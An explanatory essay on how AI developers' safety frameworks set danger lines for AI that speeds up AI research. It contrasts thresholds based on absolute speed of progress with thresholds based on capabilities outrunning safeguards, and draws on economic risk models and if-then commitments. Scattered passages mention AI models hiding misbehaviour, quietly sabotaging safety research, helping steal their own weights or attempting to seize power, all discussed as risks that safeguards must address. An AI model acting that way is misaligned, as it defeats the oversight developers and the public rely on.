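# Absolute speed or speed relative to safety readiness: how to set the danger line for AI that accelerates AI research

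## Two meanings of "too fast"

A safety framework is an AI developer's policy on which capabilities of its models it considers dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. Several large developers include the ability to do, or greatly speed up, the work of building better AI systems, so they have to decide how much speeding up is too much. Mostly they have set the line at a multiple of past progress, such as AI improving two or five times as fast as it used to. But the reason they usually give for having a line is that AI could improve faster than people can make it safe. Progress can be too fast compared with past progress or too fast compared with the safeguards it needs, and either can happen without the other.

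### Safety frameworks and the automation of AI research

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of such frameworks in 2023. By December 2025, twelve companies had published one, according to the survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to publish one.

In a typical framework, the developer describes a threat model (a plausible route from an AI model to a catastrophe) and sets the threshold at the ability a model would need to make that route possible. The developer then tests new models against this threshold. Once a model reaches it, the developer must have tighter security around the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model, which a thief could copy) and stronger restrictions on what users can get out of it. Eight of the twelve frameworks also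 contain conditions for halting development if these safeguards are not ready.

The dangers that come up most often are help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and automated AI research, which six of the twelve frameworks name. Automated research needs more explanation than the others because the research itself harms nobody. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, break AI research into choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. They count using AI for any of this work as automation, from a chatbot that suggests hypotheses to teams of artificial researchers that do everything. Their definition covers both safety and capabilities research.

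Much of this was already happening by late 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on non-public data from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), METR's main finding was that capabilities at Anthropic improved about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the previous twelve months, and that automation is probably the main reason the faster pace has lasted. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully verify this.

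Developers worry about automated research because AI systems can improve the next AI systems, which can improve the next in turn, a loop known as recursive self-improvement. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the risk is that new capabilities and dangers would emerge faster and faster, "to the point where our current oversight practices are insufficient" to find and contain them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says the risk is that all the other dangers on the company's list, such as help with weapons and sabotage by AI systems, could develop very quickly.

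Both reasons are about relative speed. On this view, acceleration is dangerous because something else doesn't speed up with it. Anthropic also mentions rapid disruption of the global balance of power, which fits this pattern less well because a sudden lead for one country could be destabilising even if its models behave well.

### Three kinds of line

A few symbols help distinguish the different lines. Let C be the capability of a developer's most advanced model, S the safeguards in place, and R(C) the safeguards that capability C requires. Let r be the current rate at which C rises, r₀ the past rate chosen as the baseline, and k a multiple such as 2 or 5.

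A **capability threshold** is a line at a particular level of ability, C*. The rule fires when

C ≥ C*

A model crosses one of Anthropic's thresholds, for example, if it can significantly help people with an undergraduate science degree make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. The threshold is the same whether the model gained this ability in a month or in ten years. A developer can set a similar threshold for AI research, at a model able to replace its whole research staff.

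An **absolute-speed threshold** is a line at a particular rate of progress. The rule fires when

r ≥ k × r₀

Safeguards appear nowhere in this formula. A developer with superb safeguards and a developer with none cross the line at the same moment.

The rate here is how fast models become more capable, not how fast researchers work. Anthropic (2026) revised its policy in April 2026 because readers could have read "doubling the rate of progress" either way. The difference is large. Progress is often measured in effective compute, which is the computing power used in training multiplied by gains in algorithmic efficiency. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a baseline year, so effective compute grows ninefold. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one, so effective compute grows 81-fold (9 × 9). If computing power still only triples,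 algorithmic efficiency has to grow 27-fold, which is three ordinary years of gains (3 × 3 × 3) in a single year.

Cotra estimates that a doubling of overall progress corresponds to researchers working roughly ten times as fast, though the figure is very uncertain. Finding better algorithms takes experiments as well as people, and experiments use computing power. In a simple model where people and experiments matter equally, output grows with the square root of labour, so making discoveries two to three times as fast requires researchers to work four to nine times as fast. Because the easy discoveries are made first, keeping up that pace requires a still larger speed-up. A rule with k = 2 is therefore much less sensitive than it seems if k = 2 is read as "twice as productive".

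A **relative-speed threshold** is a line at the point where capabilities outgrow the safeguards they require. The rule fires when

R(C) > S

This one depends on what the models can do now, what protection that calls for, and how much of that protection exists, not on past progress. S has to mean safeguards in actual use. Chan and colleagues make the same point about human oversight of AI research, noting that a company may have the staff and tools to check its AI systems' work and still skip the checking to save money or time.

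R(C) need not rise evenly with capability. A model that gets a little better at chemistry may need no new safeguards, but once it can guide a novice through making a weapon, it needs many at once. A small step in capability can therefore open a large gap, even though a larger step may open none.

Most capability thresholds are part of an if-then commitment, a promise that if a model reaches C*, certain protections will be in place or work will stop. Such a commitment compares S with R(C), but only at capability levels specified in advance, whereas a relative-speed threshold compares them continuously.

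### Four cases

The figures below are invented for illustration. Baseline progress adds 10 points a year to a capability index, and k is 2, so the absolute rule triggers at 20 points a year or more. For simplicity, the safeguards a model requires equal its capability in points, so a model at 125 requires safeguards worth 125. Four developers start the year with models at 100. The table shows their positions at the start and end of the year, and the result of each rule at the end.

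| Case | Capability C | Safeguards S | Absolute rule | Relative rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, safeguards ahead | 100 → 125 | 110 → 140 | fires | does not fire |
| Fast, safeguards behind | 100 → 125 | 105 → 115 | fires | fires |
| Slow, safeguards ahead | 100 → 110 | 130 → 135 | does not fire | does not fire |
| Slow, safeguards behind | 100 → 110 | 85 → 105 | does not fire | fires |

The two rules agree when a developer is fast and its safeguards are behind, or slow and its safeguards are ahead. They disagree about the other two cases. A fast developer whose safeguards are ahead has crossed the absolute line, but it has more protection than its models need. Whether that is a false alarm depends on whether speed is dangerous in itself and on how reliable the figure for S is. The absolute rule misses a slow developer whose safeguards are behind, because its pace hasn't increased, even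 though its model is more capable than its safeguards can handle.

Something close to the fast, safeguards-ahead case has already come up. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concerned the models that Anthropic had on 15 July 2026. METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from those models was low, but thought it plausible that they had crossed the company's threshold for accelerated research. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that by METR's calculation the company's private figures implied acceleration by a factor of 1.97, just below the threshold of 2, and that most of the researchers involved leaned towards "not crossed". Low risk does not prove that the safeguards were strong, because R(C) can also stay below S when the models do not yet need strong safeguards.

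Anthropic has also applied the reasoning behind a relative rule in practice. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development. That reason doesn't depend on progress reaching a particular multiple of past progress. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the essay in which Anthropic's chief executive announced the pause, lists "speed limits" on recursive self-improvement and the pacing of frontier AI as separate principles for legislation.

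### A gap now and a gap that is growing

"Capabilities are outrunning safeguards" can describe a position or a trend. Call the shortfall G, so that G = R(C) − S. A gap exists now if G is above zero. A gap is growing if the required safeguards rise faster than the actual ones:

R′(C) × r > s

Here s is the rate at which safeguards improve, and R′(C) is the extra protection that each added point of capability requires. Speed still matters in the relative view, through r. But safeguards can keep up with a high r if each added point requires little extra protection or if they improve just as quickly, and they can fall behind even at a low r if each point requires a lot.

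The two slow developers in the table would trigger different rules. One began the year 15 points short and ended it 5 short, so it has a gap today but will close it in six months at that pace. The other's margin fell from 30 points to 25, so it has no gap today but will have one in five years at that pace. A rule based on present position flags the first developer, even though it is catching up, while a rule based on the trend flags the second, even though it is still comfortably covered. There is a case for each, because position shows who is exposed now and the trend gives warning while there is still time to build safeguards. A threshold that only mentions capabilities "outpacing" safeguards could mean either.

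A rule about trends needs forecasts, and an absolute rule can need them too. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told investors in a filing that it had met its own speed threshold. Zinner quotes the company's explanation that it based this on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones. Waiting for observations is a problem because by the time a benchmark shows faster progress, the research behind it is already over.

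Chan and colleagues use a quantity of the same form, the "oversight gap", which is the oversight that AI research needs minus the oversight it gets. Automation can widen the gap because it produces more code and decisions per hour to check, and because people who no longer do the work by hand may lose the knowledge they need to spot errors. It can also narrow the gap, because AI systems leave detailed logs, a company can monitor them around the clock in a way that no human employee would accept, and automating routine work leaves people more time for checking. We can't tell from the size of r alone which effects are larger.

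### What safety readiness is made of

So far, S has stood for a single number for convenience, but safety readiness, the degree to which safeguards suffice for current and imminent capabilities, has at least three components.

- **Alignment** is how reliably AI systems do what their developers and users intend, without deceit or sabotage. It includes the monitoring that would catch them if they did otherwise.
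- **Security** is protection against people: thieves who want the weights, insiders who abuse their access, and users who want help with a weapon.
- **Governance** is the ability of those who must decide, from company boards to legislatures, to understand what is going on and act in time.

Safety research, security and governance will not necessarily speed up at the same rate. Chan and colleagues suggest that safety research may be harder to accelerate than capabilities research because its results are harder to measure. When a model hides its misbehaviour, it is difficult to tell whether safety is improving at all. Much security work is software, which AI can help to write, but Anthropic's 2024 security plans also included buying hardware and sweeping its premises for intruders, which a better model probably would not speed up much. Governance may be the slowest, since institutions already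 take years to understand a new technology and respond to it, although Chan and colleagues acknowledge that rapid progress could also prompt them to act.

A relative rule therefore has to specify how the components combine. The fast developer with safeguards ahead, at 140 points against a requirement of 125, might have scored 160 for alignment, 155 for security and 105 for governance. Its average is 15 points above the requirement even though governance is 20 points below it. Anthropic's recommendations to the industry for fully automated or dramatically accelerated research use the weakest component rather than the average, at least for alignment and security. Anthropic recommends that a developer at that point make strong arguments that users and thieves cannot use its models to cause a catastrophe, that its own insiders cannot do so, and that the models are unlikely to cause one by themselves.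 A very good argument for one of these claims does not make up for a missing argument for another.

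## The order and pace of technologies: ideas from 2002 to 2024

The idea that protections should be in place before dangers arrive is two decades older than AI companies' safety frameworks. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed it in 2002 for nanotechnology and engineered viruses as much as for AI. Economists later modelled whether faster progress makes a catastrophe more or less likely in the long run. Legal scholars had already been complaining for years that law changes more slowly than the things it regulates.

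### Which technology comes first

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) listed ways in which humanity could die out or permanently lose most of its potential, then considered possible responses. Bostrom argued that bans were unpromising because somebody will probably build any technology with large commercial value, and a ban is especially hard to enforce when the technology needs no rare materials or large factories. A ban that is sometimes broken may still be good enough for chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, but not for a microscopic machine that copies itself in the wild, because a single breach could kill everybody.

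Bostrom argued that people can influence how quickly technologies arrive and in what order. He recommended slowing the dangerous ones and speeding up the beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies, and called this differential technological development. In biology, it means promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors while delaying biological weapons as long as possible. In nanotechnology, it means having defences ready before many states can attack, because a technology is extremely hard to contain once many people have it.

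Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, cites the Mohists as a precedent for this practice. These thinkers in China's Warring States era spread knowledge of defensive warfare so that attacking a city would no longer be worthwhile. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, thinks Bostrom gave up on bans too early. He compares bans to house locks, which are worth having even though they don't stop a determined burglar, and adds that public opposition plausibly made some kinds of nuclear technology so costly that nobody developed them.

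Bostrom returned to the principle in the book *Superintelligence* (2014), with more emphasis on existential risks, including those from nature. He also conjectured that humanity will eventually develop every basic technology it can, as long as scientific effort continues. If so, refusing a dangerous technology only postpones it, and the useful question is what else people will have built by then.

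Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues gave the fullest account of the principle in *Differential technology development* (2022). They distinguish risk-increasing technologies from three classes that reduce risk. Safety technologies make the risky technology itself less dangerous. Defensive technologies limit the harm it can do without changing it. Substitutes provide the same benefit at lower risk, as low-emission energy does for fossil fuels. For AI, alignment techniques would be safety technologies, and better protection of computer networks would be a defensive technology. They add that the principle only works if someone can foresee what a technology will do and change when it arrives, and they conclude that both are sometimes possible.

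The principle sets no maximum speed. A world where vaccines and pathogens both advance ten times as fast could satisfy it, as long as the vaccines come first.

### Risks of staying and risks of moving

*Superintelligence* also distinguished two kinds of risk by how they relate to time. A **state risk** comes from being in a condition and accumulates for as long as that condition lasts. For example, an asteroid is more likely to hit the Earth in the next hundred years than in the next ten. A **step risk**, or transition risk, comes from moving from one condition to another. According to the forum encyclopaedia entry *state vs step risk*, the arrival of advanced AI is perhaps the clearest example of a step risk, and a step risk by itself gives no reason for or against delay.

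Suppose that humanity faces a constant yearly risk d until it completes some transition in T years, and that the transition itself carries a risk p. The chance of getting through both is

e^(−dT) × (1 − p)

Speed enters this formula through T. If d is 0.1% a year and T is 50 years, the state risk adds up to about 4.9%. Halving the time to 25 years roughly halves the state risk, to 2.5%. If p is 10%, it stays at 10%, because arriving sooner doesn't by itself make the step safer or more dangerous. The total risk falls from 14.4% to 12.2%.

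But p can depend on how well people have prepared. If the faster schedule leaves less time for preparation and pushes p above about 12.2%, it adds more risk than it removes. Waiting ten years lowers p only if people use that time to learn something that makes the step safer, and the state risk keeps accumulating in the meantime.

A lot therefore depends on the size of the state risks. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group guide to the book, reports that Bostrom judged them low compared with the step risk from AI, and so considered fast progress in computer hardware mostly undesirable. This seems at odds with the 2002 paper, in which he favored developing superintelligence early because it would help with other dangers such as nanotechnology. His principle had changed little between the two works, but he was applying it to different estimates.

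*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) estimates that delaying superintelligence by a year would cut AI risk by about 1% and raise the risk from natural catastrophes by only 0.0001%. It puts the risk of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war at 1 in 1,000 per century, or about 0.001% a year. By these estimates, delay would reduce risk much more than it would add to it. However, the 1% is by far the least certain figure, because it depends on what safety researchers would do with the extra year.

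The answer also depends on whose survival counts. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers only people alive now, nearly all of whom will die unless medicine improves dramatically. For them the state risk is enormous, and Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. He finds that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting. In his essay *full speed ahead*, Häggström criticises this exclusive focus, which leaves out everyone who might be born later.

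### A model in which faster growth is safer

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Aschenbrenner, 2020) models an economy with one sector that makes consumer goods and another that makes safety. Producing more consumer goods raises risk, and producing more safety lowers it. As people grow richer, they value extra consumption less and staying alive more, so they shift resources towards safety. In the model, faster growth makes the dangerous period more dangerous but also shorter.

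The philosopher David Thorstad objected that the worst risks come from technology, not consumption, according to Harris's *Summary* (2023) of Thorstad's paper. A later version by Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), also titled *Existential Risk and Growth*, focuses on technology.

Its simplest form has three quantities. A is the level of technology, h(A) is the yearly risk of catastrophe at that level, and v is the speed at which technology advances. Humanity passes through each level once and spends an amount of time there proportional to 1/v. Adding up the risk over all levels gives the total

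X = ∫ h(A) / v dA

and the chance of surviving for good is e^(−X). Since v is in the denominator, doubling the speed halves the time at each level and halves the risk from it. This holds even if the next levels are more dangerous than the present one, because humanity has to pass through them anyway. Stopping for ever, by contrast, is fatal. If the yearly risk stays above some fixed number, however small, catastrophe is only a matter of time. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to 1924. Life might be safer at first, but humanity would have to go through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again, and it would eventually lose if it repeated them often enough.

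X has to be finite for any of this to help, which means that the world must eventually become safer and safer. The simple model gives no reason to expect that, so the paper adds an imaginary planner who decides how much to sacrifice for safety. The planner lets people consume a share x of what technology could provide and gives up the rest, by paying for pandemic detection, say, or by forbidding a risky way of making something. The yearly risk becomes

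h = h₀ × A^α × x^β

Here h₀ sets the overall scale, α determines how much more dangerous technology becomes as it advances, and the exponent β determines how strongly restraint reduces the danger. The paper assumes that β is larger than α, so a society can reduce its risk just by holding consumption steady and spending all further growth on safety. It also assumes that β is above 1, so the first sacrifices reduce the danger more than later ones.

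Another parameter, γ, measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If γ is above 1, the planner at first sacrifices nothing for safety, and the yearly risk climbs. At some level of wealth, safety becomes worth some sacrifice, and the risk begins to fall, fast enough for civilisation to have a chance of lasting. Economists call this rise and fall a Kuznets curve. If γ is 1 or less, even the best policy ends in catastrophe.

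Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example with γ at 1.5, growth of 2% a year and a present risk of about 0.1% a year. The yearly risk peaks in roughly 25 years, and civilisation has about a 65% chance of surviving from now on. If technology jumped ten years ahead overnight, that chance would rise by about 0.7 percentage points. This gain is modest for such a large acceleration, and a small loss of safety along the way could cancel it.

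### Where the result fails

The simple model speeds up everything that affects risk in equal proportion. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show what can happen otherwise with an example in which safeguards improve on a fixed calendar. Let t be the years from now, and let the yearly risk be

h = A × (1 + t)^(−2)

The second factor stands for laws, institutions and protective tools, which improve every year at a pace that technology doesn't affect. If A grows as (1 + t)^0.5, the yearly risk is (1 + t)^(−1.5), which adds up to 2 over all future time, and the chance of survival is e^(−2), or about 14%. If A grows as (1 + t)^1.5, the yearly risk is (1 + t)^(−0.5). This still falls every year, but so slowly that the total grows without limit and the chance of survival is zero.

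Safeguards are equally good at every date in the two cases. Faster technology alone reduces humanity's chance from poor to none. Automating AI research could be this kind of acceleration if it speeds up model building much more than security or legislation. A commenter in the forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* raised a similar worry about AI, that work on unsafe systems is easier to divide up and do in parallel than work on safe ones. Extra people and money would then speed up the development of dangerous AI more than that of safe AI.

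The result can also fail for step risks, where the danger lies in discovery itself. To include them, the 2024 paper multiplies the yearly risk by v^ζ, where v is speed and ζ measures how strongly the danger responds to it. If policy stays constant, the total risk is then proportional to v^(ζ − 1).

| Value of ζ | Effect of doubling the speed on total risk |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | falls by about 29% |
| 1 | no change |
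| 2 | doubles |

The middle row matches a model by the economist Charles Jones, in which developing technology is like playing Russian roulette. Pulling the trigger faster doesn't change the risk of each pull, so if the number of pulls is fixed, only stopping early reduces the total risk. An absolute-speed threshold based on speed being dangerous in itself requires the last row, in which two breakthroughs in one year are worse than the same two a year apart.

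A planner who responds well can soften this. Once the planner has begun paying for safety, a brief acceleration lowers total risk as long as ζ is below 1 + β/(γ − 1), which is 5 with the illustration's values. But this result requires one safety measure to protect against several experiments at once. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that monitoring wastewater for new diseases works this way because it covers any number of laboratories. Protective equipment doesn't, since every laboratory needs its own. Checking AI systems' work is often more like the equipment, because each additional piece of code needs more checking.

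The favourable results also assume a planner who weighs safety against consumption sensibly, at least in the end, and the paper cites work arguing that real policy falls far short of this. A participant in the same forum discussion pointed to rivalry as a reason. Countries spend on war and dangerous technology because they fear losing to each other, and becoming richer doesn't remove that fear. AI companies could likewise have ample money for safety and still fear the delay it would cause.

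In a new version of the paper, available by December 2025, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and may easily be high. Speeding up growth raises consumption and lowers risk until growth reaches that rate, after which it raises both. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business commentary, took the paper to mean that risk "is not eliminated by waiting. It is outrun." This goes further than the model supports, because one of the main ways growth reduces risk in the 2024 version is by bringing forward severe regulation of dangerous technology.

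### Law that arrives late

The fixed calendar in the example above has a long history outside economics. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described the problem now called the **Collingridge dilemma**. While a technology is young, society could easily change it but doesn't yet know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, businesses and customers depend on the technology, so changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge advised choosing technologies and policies that are easy to correct if they prove mistaken, rather than relying on better forecasting, which he didn't think would solve the problem.

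The **pacing problem** is the related complaint that technology moves faster than the law. Gary Marchant, Braden Allenby and Joseph Herkert devoted a 2011 book to it, *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*. In Marchant's account, the gap exists because many laws assume that technology will stay roughly as it was when legislators wrote them, and because the institutions that could update those laws, such as legislatures, agencies and courts, have been getting slower.

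Acceleration makes both problems worse. For example, if a technology's dangers become visible three years before it is too entrenched to change, a legislature that needs two years to pass a law has a year to spare. If the technology develops twice as fast, the three years shrink to eighteen months, and the legislature, working at the same speed, passes the law six months too late.

Protection sometimes keeps up with technology without new laws. Nielsen gives the example of the de Havilland Comet, the first commercial jet airliner. Three crashed in the first year, the aircraft never recovered commercially, and other manufacturers quickly learned to build safer ones. The feedback was strong because the danger to customers was immediate and visible. It is much weaker when the harm is slow, hard to measure or spread across people who never bought the product. Developers would get strong feedback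 about a chatbot that insults its users, but probably not about a model that quietly sabotages safety research, since there may be no visible failure to learn from.

Both problems make differential progress harder to apply, because people have to pick out the protective technologies early, when they know least about them. The same problems help explain the appeal of setting the danger line at a multiple of the past rate of progress. That requires records of how fast AI used to improve, whereas a relative-speed threshold requires a judgement about what safeguards the coming models will need.

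### Safety work that also builds capability

The main objection to differential progress is that the same work is often both protective and dangerous. Nielsen found that well-informed people disagree about whether a given technology is obviously defensive or obviously offensive. A shield against nuclear missiles protects a country but also makes it freer to strike first. Bostrom has warned against forms of geoengineering that would let individuals drastically alter the climate, while others count geoengineering among the defences against climate change. Even vaccines, which Nielsen considers protective on balance, could help an attacker who has immunised only their own side.

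The best-known case in AI is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Researchers concerned with safety did much to develop it as a way of getting AI systems to do what people want. It also made language models far more useful, and OpenAI used it to build ChatGPT, which drew a lot of money and talent into the field. Nielsen thinks it plausible that some alignment and safety work has brought superintelligence closer and may have done harm overall.

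Paul Christiano, one of the method's pioneers, replied to this criticism in 2023. He argued that the method had sped up AI only modestly, since developers had strong commercial reasons to find something like it anyway, and that alignment researchers needed to get past the simple techniques before they could study the harder problems. The first claim is difficult to test because nobody can observe what would have happened if safety researchers had held back. It is also weaker for more original work, which competitors are less likely to have found soon afterwards.

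AI companies often make the broader argument that they have to build more capable systems to learn how to align them. Nielsen accepts this for the narrow problem of making one system behave as its makers intend. But the same work spreads knowledge of how to build powerful systems to people who may not bother to align theirs.

A better reply, and I think the natural one for the relative view, is that nobody needs to separate the two kinds of work completely.

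 A project that adds Δs to safeguards and Δc to capability narrows the gap whenever

Δs > R′(C) × Δc

where R′(C), as before, is the extra protection that each added point of capability requires. If each point requires one point of protection, a project that adds 5 points of safeguards and 2 of capability helps. One that adds 2 and 5 does harm, even if its authors call it safety research. The same test would apply to research that AI systems do themselves.

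Progress on safeguards is hard to measure separately from progress in capabilities. Richard Ren and colleagues tried to do this in *Safetywashing* (2024) by comparing models' scores on safety benchmarks with their scores on general ability. More capable models did better on many of the safety benchmarks, so a rising score could reflect ordinary progress rather than work on safety. On other benchmarks the link was weak or negative, so improvements there are easier to count as progress on safeguards.

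Safety work can also make each system less risky and still leave the world worse off. *a simple model of agi deployment risk* finds that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept larger gambles than is best for humanity, so spreading safety techniques may not always reduce the total risk. A technique that makes a dangerous launch look tolerable could lead someone to go ahead when they would otherwise have waited.

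Nielsen still sees some use in the category. Fire-resistant building materials and safer aircraft clearly belong in it, but technologies become harder to classify the further ahead one has to forecast. Nielsen therefore recommends that independent people with different outlooks regularly reassess whether a line of work is still protective. Their independence matters a good deal for AI, because a developer can sell the capability that its safety research produces.

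## Safeguards tied to capability thresholds, 2023 and 2024

Between September 2023 and May 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published the first three detailed safety frameworks. In them, the companies promised to hold models back if safeguards were late, but wrote almost nothing about how fast AI should improve. Still, a relative-speed threshold is triggered when a developer's capabilities outrun its safeguards, and a developer that kept such a promise would not let that happen.

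### Anthropic's safety levels

The first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from September 2023, defines AI Safety Levels (ASLs) for how carefully to handle a model. They are based on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for germs. A model at ASL-1, such as a program that only plays chess, plainly can't cause a catastrophe, meaning thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic put its model at the time, Claude 2, at ASL-2, for models that show early signs of dangerous abilities but are too unreliable to add much to what a search engine already provides. A model reaches ASL-3 if it substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse or shows early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help.

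Each level has two sets of protections. Containment measures must be in place before Anthropic trains the model. At ASL-3, criminals and terrorists should be unlikely to succeed in stealing the weights, and a state should be able to steal them only at significant expense. Deployment measures must be in place before anyone, including Anthropic's staff, uses the model. At ASL-3, world-class experts must test the model and be unable to get seriously dangerous help from it.

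If a test suggests that a model is near the next level and the containment measures are ready, Anthropic activates them and carries on training. If they aren't ready, it pauses training and investigates. What happens next depends on what it finds:

- If the test was too cautious and the model isn't close to the next level, Anthropic writes better tests, updates the policy and resumes.
- If the model is close, training stays paused until Anthropic has defined the next level and put its containment measures in place.
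- If the model is already past the line, Anthropic immediately locks down the weights, and senior staff including the chief executive decide whether to delete them.

These steps implement a general duty to pause or delay "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply with the safety procedures". Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* calls this duty perhaps the most notable part of the policy. The company also promised to manage its finances so it could afford a pause.

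### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's versions

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) covers four categories: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and model autonomy, which includes AI research. In each category, a model gets a score of low, medium, high or critical, both with and without safeguards. OpenAI promised to release a model only if its score with safeguards was medium or lower, and to develop it further only if that score was high or lower. Protections against theft of the model depend on its score without safeguards, since a thief could remove them.

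A model scores critical for autonomy if, among other things, it can do AI research entirely on its own, for example by finding and confirming a way to double the efficiency of computing power. OpenAI was already worried that self-improvement could outpace people's ability to respond, a concern it repeated in its 2025 framework, but it addressed this with a capability threshold.

OpenAI's score with safeguards also comes close to measuring the gap G, the protection a model needs minus the protection it has. OpenAI described the score as tracking the "net output" of capability growth and safety work. The score has only four values, but it rises when capability outpaces safeguards and falls when safeguards catch up.

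Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in May 2024, has seven "critical capability levels", the minimum abilities a model would need to cause severe harm in various ways. It has separate scales for security and for restrictions on use. One level covers models that could significantly accelerate AI research, for example by making algorithms improve three times as fast. This was an early use of the speed wording that spread from late 2024.

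| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | September 2023 | December 2023 | May 2024 |
| Capabilities | ASL-1 to ASL-3, with ASL-4 left for later | Low to critical in four categories | Seven critical levels in four domains |
| Safeguards | Containment and deployment measures for each level | Enough to bring the score down to medium for release, or high for further development | Five security levels and four deployment levels, not yet matched to capabilities |
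| If safeguards are late | Pause training or delay release | Halt release or further development | Halt, or add measures such as more precise tests |
| When to test | Every 4× in effective compute and every 3 months | Every 2× in effective compute and after major breakthroughs | Every 6× in effective compute and every 3 months of fine-tuning |

The design had spread by December 2025, when nine of the twelve companies with a framework had capability thresholds and nine had conditions for halting release, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. By then OpenAI had reduced its scale to two levels, "high" and "critical". A model at "high" needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one at "critical" also needs them during development.

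### Setting the "if" before the "then"

Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop these ideas in 2023, argued for such if-then commitments in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). He discloses a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through his spouse, who is Anthropic's president.

People can support such a promise without agreeing on when the danger will arrive. Someone who expects AI to guide novices through making weapons next year will get protections then if they are right, while someone who thinks this will never happen has to accept little more than the testing.

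In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024), Karnofsky argues that these commitments are worth making only for safeguards that are hard to build. If a protection is quick and cheap, a developer can install it once the risk seems plausible. His examples of hard ones are reliably preventing users from getting dangerous help, protecting the weights from theft, and detecting or preventing attempts by AI systems to seize power. When he wrote, nobody knew how to do the last of these reliably, or when anyone would.

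The developer therefore often has to set a capability threshold before it knows which safeguards the threshold should trigger. Karnofsky argues for doing so anyway because thorough research on thresholds, tests and safeguards could take years, and by then the risks might be much harder to prevent. He adds that developers weren't waiting for careful analysis of costs and benefits before building larger models, so they had no good excuse to wait for it before committing to protections. *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency as AI Products* (2024) makes the same case for releasing early versions of risk management practices and improving them.

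Setting the line early can also lead developers to prepare safeguards sooner. The Carnegie Endowment paper cites a statement from Anthropic that its security and other safety teams had to hire much faster to have a reasonable chance of being ready for ASL-3. A developer that takes its promise seriously will delay products if the safeguards are late, so it includes safety work in its product schedule.

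I find this a persuasive argument for setting the line. But if nobody has worked out which safeguards are required once the line is crossed, the only protection is the promise to stop.

### Why nobody has to measure speed

As before, C is the capability of a developer's best model, S is the safeguards in place, and R(C) is the safeguards that capability C requires. Suppose a framework has capability lines C₁, C₂, C₃ and so on, which require safeguards R₁, R₂, R₃. The commitment is that

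C may pass Cₙ only if S ≥ Rₙ

If the developer keeps this promise and the requirements are right, R(C) never exceeds S when a model crosses a line, so the relative-speed threshold isn't triggered there. The rule doesn't use the rate of progress r, the baseline r₀ or the multiple k.

Let aₙ be the date on which the developer could reach Cₙ if it never stopped, and bₙ the date on which the safeguards for that line are ready. The model crosses the line on the later of the two dates:

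max(aₙ, bₙ)

Suppose the safeguards take 24 months to build. A developer that could reach the line in 18 months waits six months and crosses in month 24. If AI research automation doubles its speed, it reaches the line in nine months, waits 15 and still crosses in month 24. If the safeguards take only six months, the rule allows the developer to cross in month 18 at its original speed and in month 9 at the doubled speed.

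Anthropic wrote in its first policy that if scaling outpaced safety progress, it expected to train models that only just triggered the tests for the next level, then stop until the safeguards caught up.

The promise is still harder to keep when AI improves faster. In the example, doubling the speed makes the wait two and a half times as long, and the company has to pay its staff and computing bills throughout. The rule doesn't require measuring speed, but a company is most likely to break it when AI is improving fastest.

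### When nobody has defined the safeguard

In 2023 Anthropic promised to define the tests for ASL-4 before it trained an ASL-3 model. It guessed that ASL-4 would include models whose weights would be a massive boost to a malicious AI developer, so automated AI research was above the highest level that had safeguards. It also guessed that ASL-4 protections would include security strong enough to make stealing the weights prohibitively expensive for a state, even one with help from employees and the model itself. Anthropic thought this would probably require new research and several years of planning.

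The other two frameworks had similar gaps. Google DeepMind called the technical means of reaching its strictest deployment level an open research problem. OpenAI said it would need dependable evidence of alignment to protect against critical risks, but did not specify what evidence would be enough.

If Rₙ is undefined, nobody can check whether S ≥ Rₙ, so the outcome depends on the developer's default. Anthropic's default for a model close to the next level was to stay paused until it had defined Rₙ. Google DeepMind gave itself more discretion. It planned to choose safeguards case by case, and if they were late, it could take additional measures instead of halting.

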